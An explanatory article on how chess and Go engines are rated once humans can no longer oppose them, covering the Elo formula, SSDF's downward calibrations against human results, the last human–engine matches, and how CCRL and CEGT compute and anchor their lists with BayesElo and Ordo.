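# How chess and Go engines are rated when no human can oppose or judge them

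## What does a rating measure, and why did people stop being opponents?

A chess or Go engine is a program that chooses moves in one of those games. Until the late 1990s in chess and the mid-2010s in Go, people could find out how good an engine was by playing it. The best engines are now too strong for any human opponent, so testers have them play each other, often over many thousands of games, and publish the results as rating lists. Each engine on a list has a number that looks like a human chess player's rating. Stockfish, the leading chess engine, was rated about 3650 on one well-known list in November 2026. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, was rated 2804 in December, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Whether the difference between these two numbers is meaningful depends on what a rating measures.

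### The Elo formula

Nearly all of these numbers go back to a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. The international federation, FIDE, took it up about a decade later. An Elo rating is not a mark for the quality of somebody's moves. It predicts results, and it does so only in combination with an opponent's rating. Subtract the opponent's rating from the player's and call the difference D. The share of the points that the player should expect is then

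E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. For a player 200 points above the opponent, −D/400 is −0.5, 10 to that power is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 comes to about 0.76. Kenneth Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives the figure as "a tad under 76%".

| Rating difference | Expected share for the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
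| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

The formula uses only the points scored. A player who scores 76 points in 100 games may have won 76 and lost 24, or won 52 and drawn 48, and the rating difference is the same.

The formula's assumption is easier to see when it is written as odds. The stronger player's expected share divided by the weaker player's is 10^(D/400), so every 400 rating points multiply the odds by ten, and every 200 by a little over three. If A is rated 200 points above B, and B 200 above C, then A should score about ten points against C for each one conceded. The formula assumes that results chain together in this way, but they may not. A might beat B, and B beat C, without A having that large an advantage over C, and the formula would then be wrong about A and C.

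Elo's own version used a different curve. ChessBase India's *The origin and accuracy of Elo rating* explains that Elo assumed a player's strength varies from game to game along a bell curve around its true value, and scaled the system so that a 200-point advantage meant a score of three to one. The US federation later switched to the formula above. For a 200-point gap, the scores the two curves predict differ by about one percentage point, too little to matter much in a club tournament.

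After a set of games, the federation adds up the player's expected shares and subtracts the total from the points actually scored. It multiplies the difference by a factor, K, and adds the result to the old rating. For example, a player who meets ten opponents rated 200 points lower has an expected score of 7.6. If K is 10, scoring 8.5 earns the player nine rating points. FIDE sets K four times as high for young players and beginners as for anyone who has ever reached 2400, so that newcomers reach their proper level quickly.

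The rating system works tolerably well for people. Regan notes that players with a 200-point advantage in fact score slightly under 75%, and attributes this to uncertainty in the ratings themselves, but still considers the system reasonably reliable for projections.

### Level, anchor and pool

The prediction and the update depend on the difference between the two players' ratings, D, not on how high the ratings are. A player rated 2000 should score 76% against one rated 1800. If 500 points were added to every rating in the federation, the two players would be rated 2500 and 2300, but D would still be 200 and the prediction would still be 76%. Each player would also gain or lose the same number of points as before, so later games would not return the scale to its old level. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo call Elo ratings "expressly relative" for this reason.

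Somebody therefore has to choose the level by setting the rating of one player or the average rating of a group. This fixed point is usually called an anchor. The US federation chose 1500 for the average registered club player, a choice ChessBase India describes as arbitrary. Engine testers use programs as anchors in the same way. Pohl (2026), who tests engines privately on two notebook computers, sets one release, Stockfish 19, at exactly 3905 and calculates every other rating relative to it. Pohl calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, arguing that no human or realistic Elo number has existed for engines since they passed human strength.

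Different testers anchor their scales at different points, so the same program gets very different ratings. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, reported Stockfish 18 at 3612 on the testing group CEGT's list in February 2026. Pohl has it at 3875. The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a volunteer group that has published ratings since 2005, also keeps lists for chess variants with shuffled starting positions. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) shows Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one of these and 3829 on another. Conditions and opponents also vary between all these lists, but there is no correct overall level that any of them should match.

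Rating differences between engines can be more consistent across lists than the ratings themselves, but they still depend on the games that produced them. Stockfish 18's ratings on the two CCRL variant lists are 264 points apart, yet it stands exactly 95 points above the engine Dragon 3.3 on both. The engine Halogen 16, however, trails Stockfish 18 by 198 points on the first list and by 121 on the second.

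Those games link players, directly or through common opponents, into a rating pool. Suppose two chess clubs never play each other, and each has an average rating of 1500 and a champion rated 1900. The champions may be equally strong, or one club may have only beginners. If everyone in the second club gained 300 points, the new ratings would fit that club's past results exactly as well as the old ones. Only games between the clubs could show how their players compare, and it would take a fair number of them, since a handful of games gives only a very rough estimate of a rating difference.

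Players start at 1500 on the chess server Lichess, and their ratings there often end up higher than their FIDE or Chess.com ratings. In response to complaints that this is inflation, Lichess's *FAQ* points out that ratings from different systems cannot be compared. *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), a master's thesis about a self-taught chess program, makes the same point about engines. The best engines were then estimated to be rated above 3200, but computers had played too few games against people with FIDE ratings to work out how the two pools relate.

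### The conditions of an engine game

An engine represents the board, evaluates each position it examines as a number, and searches through possible continuations. How well it plays depends heavily on how long it may search, so a rating means little without the time control, the thinking time each side gets. CCRL's main list uses 40 moves in 15 minutes, or 15 minutes for the game with 10 seconds added per move, and its testers adjust these times to the speed of one reference processor. Pohl's longest tests give each engine 30 minutes plus 5 seconds per move.

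Testers also choose where the games start. An opening book, which is a set of prepared positions or opening sequences, keeps two engines from repeatedly playing much the same game. One list header from CCRL (2026) specifies general books of up to 12 moves and endgame tablebases for three, four and five pieces.

A tablebase stores the proven result of every position with a given small number of pieces, kings included. Computers build these tables exhaustively, without relying on judgement. The tables for seven pieces take up 140 terabytes. Even the smallest tables overturned beliefs held by strong players, who had assumed that in the ending of king and queen against king and rook, the rook must stay close to its king. The table showed that the rook could often move away and harass from a distance, holding out for as many as 31 moves. In 1978 Ken Thompson, who had computed the table, challenged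 the grandmaster Walter Browne to win the ending against it. Browne failed at the first attempt, but after long study he captured the rook at the second, on the fiftieth and last move that the rules allowed.

When two Go players are unevenly matched, the weaker one takes Black and places handicap stones, usually between two and nine, on the board before White's first move. The number of stones needed to even out the results is a rough measure of the difference in strength. In chess, the stronger player gives odds instead, by starting without a pawn or a piece, or with less time.

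### How people dropped out

The first designers of chess machines wanted to beat the best human players, so they did not need a separate scale for machines. Chances to play those people were rare, so the designers tried to forecast where a machine would stand on the human rating scale. Their goal came within reach in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, with two wins, one loss and three draws. The win was narrow and Deep Blue was a purpose-built supercomputer. For some years afterwards, champions could still draw matches against commercial programs. In late 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4–2, and serious matches on level terms between champions and engines more or less ended. In 2015, Lai wrote that the best humans had no realistic chance against an engine running on a smartphone.

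Go followed ten years later, and the change was much faster. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the age, 4–1. Expert commentators at first thought move 37 of the second game might be a mistake. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0, and DeepMind retired it from competition.

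Pride and money were part of why these contests ended, but there was also a measurement problem. A game gives the most information about two players when its result is in doubt. If an engine scores 99 points in 100 games against a grandmaster, the rating formula puts it about 800 points ahead. If one of the grandmaster's draws had been a loss, the engine would have scored 99.5 and the estimate would have been about 920. A hundred games at a serious time control would take a professional months, while two engines of similar strength can play thousands in a few days. FIDE also no longer accepts games against computers for its rating lists, so such a match would not count towards human ratings.

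### The rules as referee

Chess and Go engines can be measured without human opponents or judges because the rules decide the result. Regan remarks that the rules of chess fit on a postcard, and they settle every finished game: checkmate wins, while stalemate, a threefold repetition or fifty moves without a capture or pawn move make a draw. People can therefore check the result even when the moves would baffle a world champion. Many other fields, such as diving and figure skating, need judges who can tell a good performance from a bad one, so a performer whom no judge could follow would be hard to score.

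Engine testers rely completely on results that no human has to judge. In Pohl's longest tests, software runs each game until mate or a draw under the rules, or stops it once only five pieces remain and reads the result from a tablebase. Pohl's table from November 2026 is based on 27,000 such games.

In Go, two people normally end a game by agreeing which stones are dead and then counting. Programs can instead use a version of the rules under which they play on until nothing on the board is in dispute, so that the count is mechanical.

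The rules of chess and Go determine who won, but not whether a particular move was good or why, so a rating calculated from results doesn't show this either. The rating also depends on which opponents the program played.

### 3650 against 2840

CCRL's main list, played at 40 moves in 15 minutes, rated Stockfish at about 3650 in November 2026. Carlsen's FIDE rating on 1 March 2026 was 2840, according to the Chess.com report *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026). The formula converts this 810-point difference into an expected score of about 99.1% for the engine, which leaves the human player roughly one draw in every 53 games. Carlsen's later fall to 2804 raises the engine's expected score only to 99.2%.

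Other choices change the human's expected score much more. With CEGT's rating of 3612 for Stockfish 18, a player rated 2840 should score about 12 points in a thousand games. With Pohl's 3875 for the same program, the expected total is below 3, although Pohl uses the label "Celo" expressly to rule out such comparisons. The shape of the curve also matters at a gap this large. A bell curve like Elo's, scaled to give 75% at 200 points, predicts that the human would score about 0.3% of the points at the 810-point difference, while the present formula predicts 0.9%.

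All of these calculations predict that the engine would win almost every game, and nobody seriously disputes that. Their estimates of how often it would fail to win differ severalfold, and there aren't enough games to show which is most accurate. Carlsen's 2840 rating comes from games between people and Stockfish's 3650 from games between programs, and almost no games connect the two groups.

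## How were chess engines' ratings tied to human ratings, and how did the tie end?

For some years, people and programs played each other often enough for testers to try to rate both on one scale. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF, its Swedish initials) made the main attempt, starting its rating list in 1984. Its members tested chess computers and programs at home at human tournament speed, with two hours for the first 40 moves. A normal match lasted 20 games. By the end of 1994, 132 volunteers had played well over 40,000 games, and one of them had contributed 5,770.

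### Games against Swedish players

Nearly all of these games were between machines, so they couldn't establish how the list's ratings compared with human ratings. To link the two, SSDF's members also played what the association called "several hundred games" between computers and people in serious tournaments. If computers with an average list rating of 1900 score 50% against people who average 1850, the list is 50 points too high. The testers then subtract 50 points from every computer's rating, including those of computers that have never played a human.

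SSDF was confident that a computer that played enough games against Swedes would end up close to its list rating. It was reassured by the yearly Aegon tournament in the Netherlands, where computers' results against people agreed fairly well with the list. But even if every human rating were exact, 300 to 500 games between evenly matched opponents would leave a margin of error of roughly 25 to 30 points either way in the estimated level.

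The human scale was uncertain too. SSDF used Swedish ratings, and in about 1995 it estimated that American ratings were 150 points higher for the same strength. It lowered the estimate to 50 points in a later version of the same text, which Laight copied into a forum discussion (*Chess Tiger*, 1999).

### Seven cuts, all downward

SSDF moved its list several times as human results came in. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page records the changes.

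| Year | Cut in points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 49 | 49 |
| 1985 | 23 | 72 |
| 1986 | 17–22 | 89–94 |
| 1987 | about 3 | 92–97 |
| 1988 | about 18 | 110–115 |
| 1989 | about 70 | 180–185 |
| 2000 | 100 | 280–285 |

Each cut corrected ratings that had overstated how well computers would score against people. Before the two cuts of 1985, a computer equal in strength to its human opponent would have been rated 72 points higher than that opponent, and the formula would have predicted a score of 60% for it rather than 50%. The second 1985 cut implies that the first was too small, and the 1986 cut implies that the list was still about 20 points too high.

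In 1987 the list and the results against humans practically agreed. They differed by 3 points, too few to measure without tens of thousands of games. The 18-point difference in 1988 was also within the margin of error for a few hundred games. The 70-point difference in 1989 was outside that margin, only two years after the list had seemed right. Either the earlier results against humans had been misleading, or the newer computers had gained more on each other than on people.

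SSDF then left the level alone for eleven years, while the programs improved enormously. In 2000 it subtracted another 100 points because the top of the list was too high compared with humans. All seven corrections lowered the ratings, whereas if the calibration errors had been due to chance, at least one correction would probably have raised the ratings. This suggests that something kept pushing the ratings above the human scale, although the seven corrections are not independent, since the second cut of 1985 may have completed the first.

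One difficulty was that newer programs' ratings depended less directly on games against humans. Boak (1999), in *Odds of ratings drift being 196 poinys off of Fide ratings?*, described how this could overstate a program's strength against people. Testers first rate some programs against people, then rate each new generation of programs by its games against the previous one. If programmers mostly improve tactical calculation, a new version may beat its predecessor heavily but gain much less against a strong human who exploits its poor long-term planning. Its rating would still rise by the full amount. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Crafty, objected in the same exchange that none of the computers in SSDF's original pool were active any more. SSDF kept those computers' old games in its calculation, so a chain of results still connected current programs to them, but the chain was getting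 longer.

By December 1999 the program Chess Tiger was rated 2696 on the list. Only 11 people in the world had a higher FIDE rating, and Laight asked whether that could be correct. Hyatt replied that if monkeys played chess only with other monkeys, some of them could easily have ratings over 2800.

### Too high at the top, too low at the bottom

In May 2000, a few months before SSDF made its last cut, somebody on the same forum proposed lowering the list by about 200 points. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, answered that no single shift would correct the list, because it rated the top programs too high compared with human players and the weakest too low. Tomic thought the list exaggerated the rating differences between programs because they all had much the same strengths and weaknesses.

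For example, two programs might be rated 2650 and 1850 on the list but perform against people like players rated 2550 and 1950. Subtracting 100 points from both corrects the stronger program's rating but lowers the weaker one's to 1750, which is 200 points too low instead of 100. To correct both ratings, the testers would have to shrink the gap between them from 800 points to 600.

Tomic suggested doing this inside the rating formula by replacing the 400 with a number between 200 and 300 when both players are computers. A score of 76% would then mean a gap of 100 to 150 points instead of 200. Tomic gave no data for that range but proposed finding the right number by fitting it to human–computer results at both ends of the list. In August SSDF cut every rating on the list by 100 points, which lowered Chess Tiger's from 2696 to about 2596. If Tomic was right, this cut made the weakest programs'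 ratings less accurate.

In 2000 there was some evidence of the programs' overall level on the human scale, but little about the rating distances between them. Koroljow (2000), in *More Inferences from Chris Carson's Data*, analysed 168 games between people and programs running on ordinary processors of the time. The programs won 78, drew 60 and lost 30 against opponents with an average FIDE rating of 2419. A single program rated 2542 would be expected to score the same. Koroljow simulated the games a million times under each assumption about how widely the programs' ratings differed, and put their average rating between 2504 and about 2595 with 95% confidence.

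The reduced list looks plausible beside these figures, since one of the best programs should be above the average. However, the 168 games were spread over 30 combinations of program and hardware, some of which had played only once. The games were enough to estimate a rough level for the whole group, but they provided very little evidence about whether two programs 300 points apart on the list were also 300 points apart against people.

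### The last serious games against people

Afterwards the strongest programs met the strongest players in a short series of matches and tournaments. Regan puts the number of notable human–computer games played under standard tournament conditions over four decades in the low hundreds, with at most a dozen for any major version of a program. These are the main results Regan lists against elite opposition from 2000 to 2006.

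| Year | Program | Opposition | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Deep Junior | Dortmund tournament | 4.5 out of 9 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4 out of 8 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior | Garry Kasparov | 3 out of 6 |
| 2003 | Fritz X3D | Garry Kasparov | 2 out of 4 |
| 2004 | Hydra, Fritz, Deep Junior | Bilbao team match | 8.5 out of 12 |
| 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams | 5.5 out of 6 |
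| 2005 | Hydra, Junior, Fritz | Bilbao team match | 8 out of 12 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4 out of 6 |

Until the end of 2003, computers and the best human players looked equally strong. The statistician Jeff Sonas counted seven drawn matches in a row and, in *Man vs Machine* (2003), doubted that computers would inevitably overtake the best players. A year later, in Bilbao, the human team lost the first round 0.5–2.5 (ChessBase, 2004) and never caught up. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) identified that match as the turning point.

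The matches are flawed as rating evidence because a result can connect a rating list to the human scale only if the program that played the grandmaster is also on the list, running on similar hardware. Hydra was a special-purpose machine that home testers could not run. Deep Junior used eight processors at Dortmund, according to Koroljow's data. SSDF estimated that doubling a computer's clock speed added about 70 rating points, so differences in hardware could matter as much as any of SSDF's cuts.

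Programs also played in ordinary tournaments, where the opposition was weaker. In *Computers vs computers and humans*, Sonas (2003) used such events to estimate the leading programs' ratings on the human scale, and put Junior at about 2800 and Shredder and Fritz at 2700 to 2720. Shredder had just scored 8.5 out of 10 in a tournament in Argentina against opponents averaging 2445, for a performance rating of about 2740. It scored 8.5 out of 10 again in a second tournament at the same place, against opponents 120 points weaker, for a performance rating of 2620.

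Sonas had noticed a similar pattern more widely. The strongest computers scored worse than the formula predicted against humans rated more than 100 points below them, and better than predicted against players rated over 2600. If this pattern holds, a computer has no single human rating, because its rating depends on whom it plays. But Sonas was still researching the effect, and the two Shredder results are poor evidence for it. A program performing at the level of the first tournament should have scored about 9.2 in the second, so the 120-point rating difference comes from a difference of 0.7 in the score over ten games.

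Doubts about the level of SSDF's ratings had also returned. Three years after the 100-point cut, Sonas (2003) questioned the list's high ratings in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*.

The conditions of the 2006 match favoured Kramnik. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and co-author of the engine Komodo, described them in the forum discussion *CCRL scaling versus human player* (Picado and Kaufman, 2019). Kramnik could see Deep Fritz's opening book during the game and had a copy of the program to practise against for months beforehand. Deep Fritz could use endgame tablebases only up to five pieces. Jorge Picado disputed that the tablebase limit was a handicap, because grandmasters have blundered in endings of that size. Kaufman complained that nobody had acknowledged the match as a handicap match. Deep Fritz won anyway, and the score may understate its strength by an amount that nobody can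 calculate.

### Was CCRL too low near 2800?

Asked about the newer list from CCRL, Kaufman argued that its ratings near 2800 were conservative, although many people assumed that engine lists overrated the programs. He said an engine rated 2700 there would earn a FIDE rating above 2800 if it ran on CCRL's modest standard hardware with a good opening book.

The argument starts with Junior, which Kaufman says achieved a 2700 result in nine games against top players in 1998. That version is too old to be on CCRL's list, but Kaufman estimated by extrapolation that it would be rated no higher than 2600 there, although CCRL's hardware is much faster than anything available in 1998. Deep Fritz 10, which beat Kramnik, is on the list at 2830.

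The Junior result is probably the one from Dortmund. Regan's table has no other nine-game event for the program, and its opponents there averaged 2702, so an even score gives a performance rating of 2702. But Dortmund was in 2000, not 1998, and Junior ran on eight processors. The hardware gap was therefore smaller than Kaufman supposed, and the program was a later version that might warrant a list rating above 2600.

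Kramnik was rated about 2750 in 2006. Deep Fritz's four points out of six against him amount to a performance 120 points higher, or 2870, compared with its 2830 on CCRL's list. Half a point less would have made the performance about 2810, and half a point more about 2940, so six games are too few to show whether CCRL's level was too low, too high or right. The concessions to Kramnik are a reason to think it was too low. The 24 games in Bilbao and Hydra's rout of Adams also suggest this, though they bear less directly on any particular list rating.

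### Shrinking the gaps to 70% or 85%

Kaufman thought that CCRL's ratings were too low around 2800 and that they also exaggerated the gaps between engines. He endorsed another forum member's proposal to shrink engine rating differences to 70% of their size, and thought that figure suited CEGT's list. BayesElo, the program CCRL uses to calculate its ratings, already narrows the gaps, so he thought "maybe 85% or so" was right for CCRL's slower games and 70% for its fast ones.

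A percentage alone does not convert a rating. The calculation also needs a point where somebody knows, or assumes, how the scales correspond:

human rating = H + f × (engine rating − C)

Here C is a list rating, H is the corresponding human rating, and f is the shrinking factor. Suppose an engine rated 2700 on CCRL's list corresponds to a human rating of 2800, as Kaufman's remarks suggest. With a factor of 85%, Stockfish's 3650 then becomes about 3610, because the shrinking roughly cancels the effect of the higher starting point. With 70%, it becomes 3465. Carlsen, at 2840, could expect a draw about once in 42 games if Stockfish's human rating is 3610, once in 19 if it is 3465, and once in 53 if the list rating needs no conversion.

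Kaufman gave no calculation for either percentage, but the two results in the argument about CCRL's level allow a rough one. Junior was rated 2600 on the list and 2702 against people, and Deep Fritz 2830 on the list and 2870 against people. A list gap of 230 points thus corresponds to a human gap of 168, or 73%. This is close to the proposed 70%, but it is weak evidence, because one of the two list ratings is a guess and the factor is very sensitive to the result of the Kramnik match. Half a point less for Deep Fritz in that match would lower the factor to 46%, and half a point more would raise it to 104%, meaning no shrinking at all.

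Other estimates disagree about where the shrinking applies. A contributor to the forum thread *Vintage .... Rating List Winboard from June 1999 (16:42)* thought that gaps between 2600 and 3500 on CEGT's list, calculated with the rating program Ordo, were 1.5 times too large, a factor of 67%. The same contributor thought that gaps between 1900 and 2600 on CCRL's list were too small, because the small engine Micro-Max was rated 1900 but was obviously weaker than a person with that rating. Tomic, by contrast, had thought that weak programs were rated too low, but that was on a different list and with programs from two decades earlier.

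The contributor also assumed that the CCRL and FIDE scales agree at 2600, whereas Kaufman put the FIDE rating more than 100 points higher than the CCRL rating at 2700. With a factor of 70%, Stockfish's CCRL rating of 3650 converts to 3335 from the contributor's starting point, 130 points lower than from Kaufman's.

Sonas observed that computers scored less than expected against much weaker people. This is better support for some shrinking because it rests on more games, but it does not yield a percentage. All the human evidence also stops far below the ratings people now want to convert. No human rating reaches 2900, as the contributor to the thread noted, so an estimate for Stockfish extrapolates another 750 points from results below that level.

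### The lists after 2005

CCRL and CEGT began publishing in 2005, when the connection to human ratings was already weak. SSDF had last corrected its ratings five years earlier, and its top ratings were in dispute again. Grandmasters had just started losing the elite matches, and 2005 seems to be the last year in which a strong grandmaster beat a top program in a serious game on level terms. The new groups built their lists from games between engines. Their ratings still resembled human ones (Deep Fritz's was 2830, for example), but hardly any new results against humans would be available to correct them.

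John Kominek, who runs engine tests, discussed SSDF's cuts in De Billoëz's forum thread *Real engine ELO* (2026). He thought the association's data for linking the scales had never been as good as one would have liked. But he credited its testers with doing what they could, and with playing new test computers against old ones to keep the list continuous when the hardware changed.

SSDF continued its rating list for 23 years after its last recorded correction, a cut in 2000. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) drew on 162,991 games by 435 computers. A version of Lc0, a neural-network engine, topped the list. It had reached 3610 after its first 297 games and was the first program on the list to pass 3600. Its rating was about 1,000 points above Chess Tiger's after the 2000 cut, and more than 1,700 points above that of Mephisto Polgar, a 1989 chess computer whose rating would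 be about 1870 after the same cut. SSDF regarded matches between programs more than 400 points apart as meaningless, so linking Lc0 to Mephisto Polgar required a chain of at least five pairings. The association discontinued the list at the end of 2023.

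## How does an engine-only rating list arrive at its numbers?

In early September 2026, CCRL's testers began playing games with a new release, Stockfish 19. Banks announced two runs, one on a single processor core and another, a few days later, on four. The two versions get separate ratings. For either rating to be meaningful, the testers have to make their computers comparable, choose openings and opponents, and collect hundreds of games. A program then calculates the ratings of all the engines on the list together.

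### From a new release to a set of games

CCRL's testers use their own computers and adjust the time control to match a standard machine with an Intel i7-4770k processor at 3.5 GHz. Each tester finds the adjustment by running an old version of Stockfish as a speed test.

CCRL's published testing conditions give the formula for an earlier standard, which allowed 40 minutes for 40 moves and used the engine Crafty as a speed test. The reference machine finished that test in 48 seconds, so a tester whose machine needed s seconds set the clock to 40 × s/48 minutes. A machine that took 55 seconds got 45.8 minutes, rounded to 46. The correction is exact only for the engine in the speed test, since another engine may run relatively better on one processor than on another. The test also uses just one core, so an engine that can use four keeps the full benefit, which raises its rating.

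Testers may use any general opening book, meaning one not tuned to a particular engine. Kirill Kryukov, who wrote CCRL's data scripts, explained that a single standard book would be easy for one tester but not for a large team, because everyone has preferences. Testers switch off the engines' own books, and an engine that cannot play without its own book cannot take part. They also switch off pondering, which is thinking during the opponent's time, and learning between games.

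The testers also choose the opponents. In a gauntlet, one common format, the new engine plays a match against each of several established engines. A match normally lasts 30 games, or 60 if the pairing is interesting, and testers try to avoid opponents about 400 points stronger or weaker. If half the games between two equal engines end in draws, a 30-game match has a margin of error of nearly 90 points either way, so a useful rating takes many matches. By October 2021, Stockfish 12 had played 1,612 games on the main list, enough to cut the margin to about 12 points.

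Most games end under the rules of chess, but some of CCRL's testers have let the software declare a draw when both engines evaluate the position as roughly equal for a set number of moves. Kryukov opposed this, although it saves a lot of time. The results of these games depend on the engines' own evaluations.

### One calculation over all the games

CCRL recalculates every rating from all the games on file whenever it updates a list, whereas FIDE adjusts a player's existing rating after new games. *Stockfish 15 64-bit 1CPU and 4CPU Gauntlets for CCRL 40/15* (Banks, 2022) includes a version of the main list calculated from 1,394,344 games that 25 testers had run between 3,092 programs since 2005.

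The method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the ratings that make the recorded results most probable. Suppose one engine has beaten another 76 times and lost 24 times, with no draws. If the gap were 200 points, the formula would give the stronger engine a 76% chance of winning each game, and multiplying the chances of all 100 results gives the probability of the whole record. The same record is about 28 times less probable with a gap of 100 points and about 15 times less probable with a gap of 300, so the best estimate is 200.

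With thousands of engines, the program finds the best combination of ratings by starting from a guess and adjusting it repeatedly until the ratings stop changing. In the plain Elo version, this happens when each engine's expected points against the opponents it played equal the points it scored. Stockfish's rating can therefore change without Stockfish playing, because new games can change the ratings of its past opponents, and its own rating depends on theirs.

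CCRL calculates its ratings with BayesElo, a free program by Rémi Coulom, while CEGT uses Ordo. An older program, EloStat, treated all of an engine's opponents as a single opponent with their average rating. In *Bayesian Elo Rating*, Coulom showed the problem with an example of three games in which A beats B, B draws with C, and C beats D. The only direct evidence about B and C is a draw, yet EloStat put B 218 points above C. Although B had lost to A, A's high rating raised the average rating of B's opponents, which raised B's rating too. BayesElo, which allows for White's advantage of about 33 points, put C 16 points ahead of B because C had drawn with the black pieces.

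BayesElo also mildly assumes that engines are close in strength, an assumption called a prior. Without it, an engine that won all its games would have no finite rating, because a larger gap would always make its results more probable. With it, one win gives a gap of 82 points in Coulom's example, and ten wins out of ten give 338. The prior matters little for an engine with a thousand games and a mixed record.

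### Where the overall level comes from

Game results don't set the overall level of the ratings, so the testers also have to choose an anchor that does. *Ordo 1.0.9 (new features for testers)*, a forum thread about the program, lists options for fixing the pool's average rating, the rating of one engine, or the ratings of several.

The fullest account of how CCRL sets the overall level of its ratings is in a forum thread from about 2012, *CCRL live lists with 100 Elo reduction*. CCRL's testing conditions do not cover it. Adam Hair, a member of the group, wrote that CCRL took 14 engines that were also on SSDF's list on 24 November 2006 and made their average CCRL rating match their average SSDF rating. Hair did not know whether this was a simple or a weighted average because he had never asked Kryukov for the details.

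CCRL's rating level thus originally came from games against Swedish players, but indirectly, through SSDF's list, and six years after SSDF had last corrected that list. The two groups also tested at different time controls, so the 14 engines had the same average rating on both lists even though they played under different conditions.

In about 2012 CCRL subtracted 100 points from every rating. Banks explained that the ratings had been much higher than those on other lists and that the group wanted to bring them into line. Hair added that a majority of members had agreed the ratings were too high, and that the cut had nothing to do with statistical accuracy. The cut did not align CCRL with CEGT, which had been about 50 points lower but took 200 points off its own ratings, so the difference grew to 150.

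Hair asked whether CCRL should drop the resemblance to human ratings and set the top engine to zero, so that every other rating would show how far an engine was behind. One reader disliked the idea because chess players have a feel for what 2000 or 3000 means. Ordo's author, who posts as michiguel, objected that a reference point should change as little as possible, and the top engine changes all the time. Michiguel preferred to use the average of about 16 engines that had played many games and covered a wide range of strength.

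Nobody seems to have documented whether the 14 engines from 2006 still fix CCRL's level.

### What a draw is worth

Ordo counts a draw as half a point, as FIDE does, so two draws have the same effect as one win and one loss. BayesElo instead calculates separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. This requires an extra number, drawElo, which sets how often two equal engines should draw. If D is the rating gap, d is drawElo and White's advantage is left out, the stronger engine's chances are

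P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − D)/400))

P(loss) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d + D)/400))

and the remaining probability belongs to the draw. BayesElo's default drawElo is 97.3, which means that equal engines should draw 27% of their games. A drawElo of 194 raises this to 51%.

Some algebra turns the draw probability into

P(draw) = (10^(d/200) − 1) × P(win) × P(loss)

The first factor does not depend on the ratings, so one draw has the same effect as one win plus one loss when the program looks for the most probable ratings. Muller, in *more on engine testing*, described this as making a draw twice as significant as a win or a loss.

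Take two strong engines that play 100 games, of which the better one wins 10, draws 88 and loses 2. It scores 54 points, and the plain Elo gap is 400 × log10(54/46), or about 28 points. For BayesElo the record is equivalent to 98 wins and 90 losses, and the most probable gap is the one at which

98 × (1 − P(win)) = 90 × (1 − P(loss))

The same games give a rating gap of about 20 points with drawElo at 97.3 and about 30 with drawElo at 194. A higher drawElo makes the many draws less surprising, so they are weaker evidence that the two engines are close in strength.

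The gap on a published list may be different again, because BayesElo can multiply all gaps by a scale factor before printing them. Coulom's documentation does not mention this scaling. In the forum thread *BayesianElo or Ordo ?*, Kaufman (2021) asked whether an engine that scores 76% would be less than 200 points ahead in BayesElo if many of its games were draws. Another member ran the program on 10,000 games with 52% wins and 48% draws, and it printed a gap of 160. The formulas above give 171 with the default drawElo, so the program apparently multiplied the gap by about 0.93.

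With that factor, a small BayesElo gap also gives the same expected score as a plain Elo gap of the same size. If the program always chooses the factor this way, it uses 0.74 for a drawElo of 194.

| Calculation for 10 wins, 88 draws, 2 losses | Gap before scaling | Gap after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Elo, as in Ordo | 28 | 28 |
| BayesElo, drawElo 97.3 | 20 | 19 |
| BayesElo, drawElo 194 | 30 | 22 |

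Before scaling, the higher drawElo seems to put BayesElo slightly above plain Elo. After scaling, both BayesElo figures are lower.

The choice of rating program is only one reason lists disagree. In 2021 CCRL's main list had Stockfish 12 only 43 points above Stockfish 11, while CEGT's had it 95 points above. A CCRL tester who posts as Modern Times ran CCRL's games through Ordo and got 52 points, so the treatment of draws accounted for only about 9 points of the 52-point difference between the two lists. Ed Schröder, the author of the engine Rebel, first got 87 points from Ordo because the calculation held four engines, including Stockfish 11, at their BayesElo ratings. Without those fixed ratings, the same games gave 53.

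### The recalculation of January 2024

Until January 2024, CCRL used BayesElo's default values for drawElo and White's advantage. Coulom had obtained them from 29,610 games in the WBEC engine tournament, and Kaufman dated them to around 2006, when engines were much weaker and drew less often. Kaufman suspected the old drawElo made progress at the top of CCRL's lists look smaller than it was.

The lists already differed in a way that fitted this suspicion. rebel13.nl (2021) compared top ratings year by year and found that since 2006 they had risen by 585 points on CCRL's list and by 778 on CEGT's. In July 2020, Kaufman had noticed in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* that the two lists agreed near 3500, but that CCRL rated engines at the level of strong amateurs perhaps 200 to 250 points higher than CEGT did.

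CCRL's testers examined BayesElo's default settings in the first days of 2024. In *CCRL question re bayeselo*, Modern Times (2024) reported running the whole main database through Ordo, which estimated that equal opponents drew 49.59% of their games. BayesElo's default drawElo implied 27%. Another tester, Gabor Szots, gave BayesElo the command "mm 1 1", which makes it estimate White's advantage and drawElo from the games, and got a drawElo of 194, almost exactly double the default. Modern Times wondered why BayesElo did not estimate these values automatically.

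Within about a week, CCRL had recalculated all its lists with the new command. It announced that the rating gap between the bottom and top engines had grown and was now similar to the gap in Ordo's ratings.

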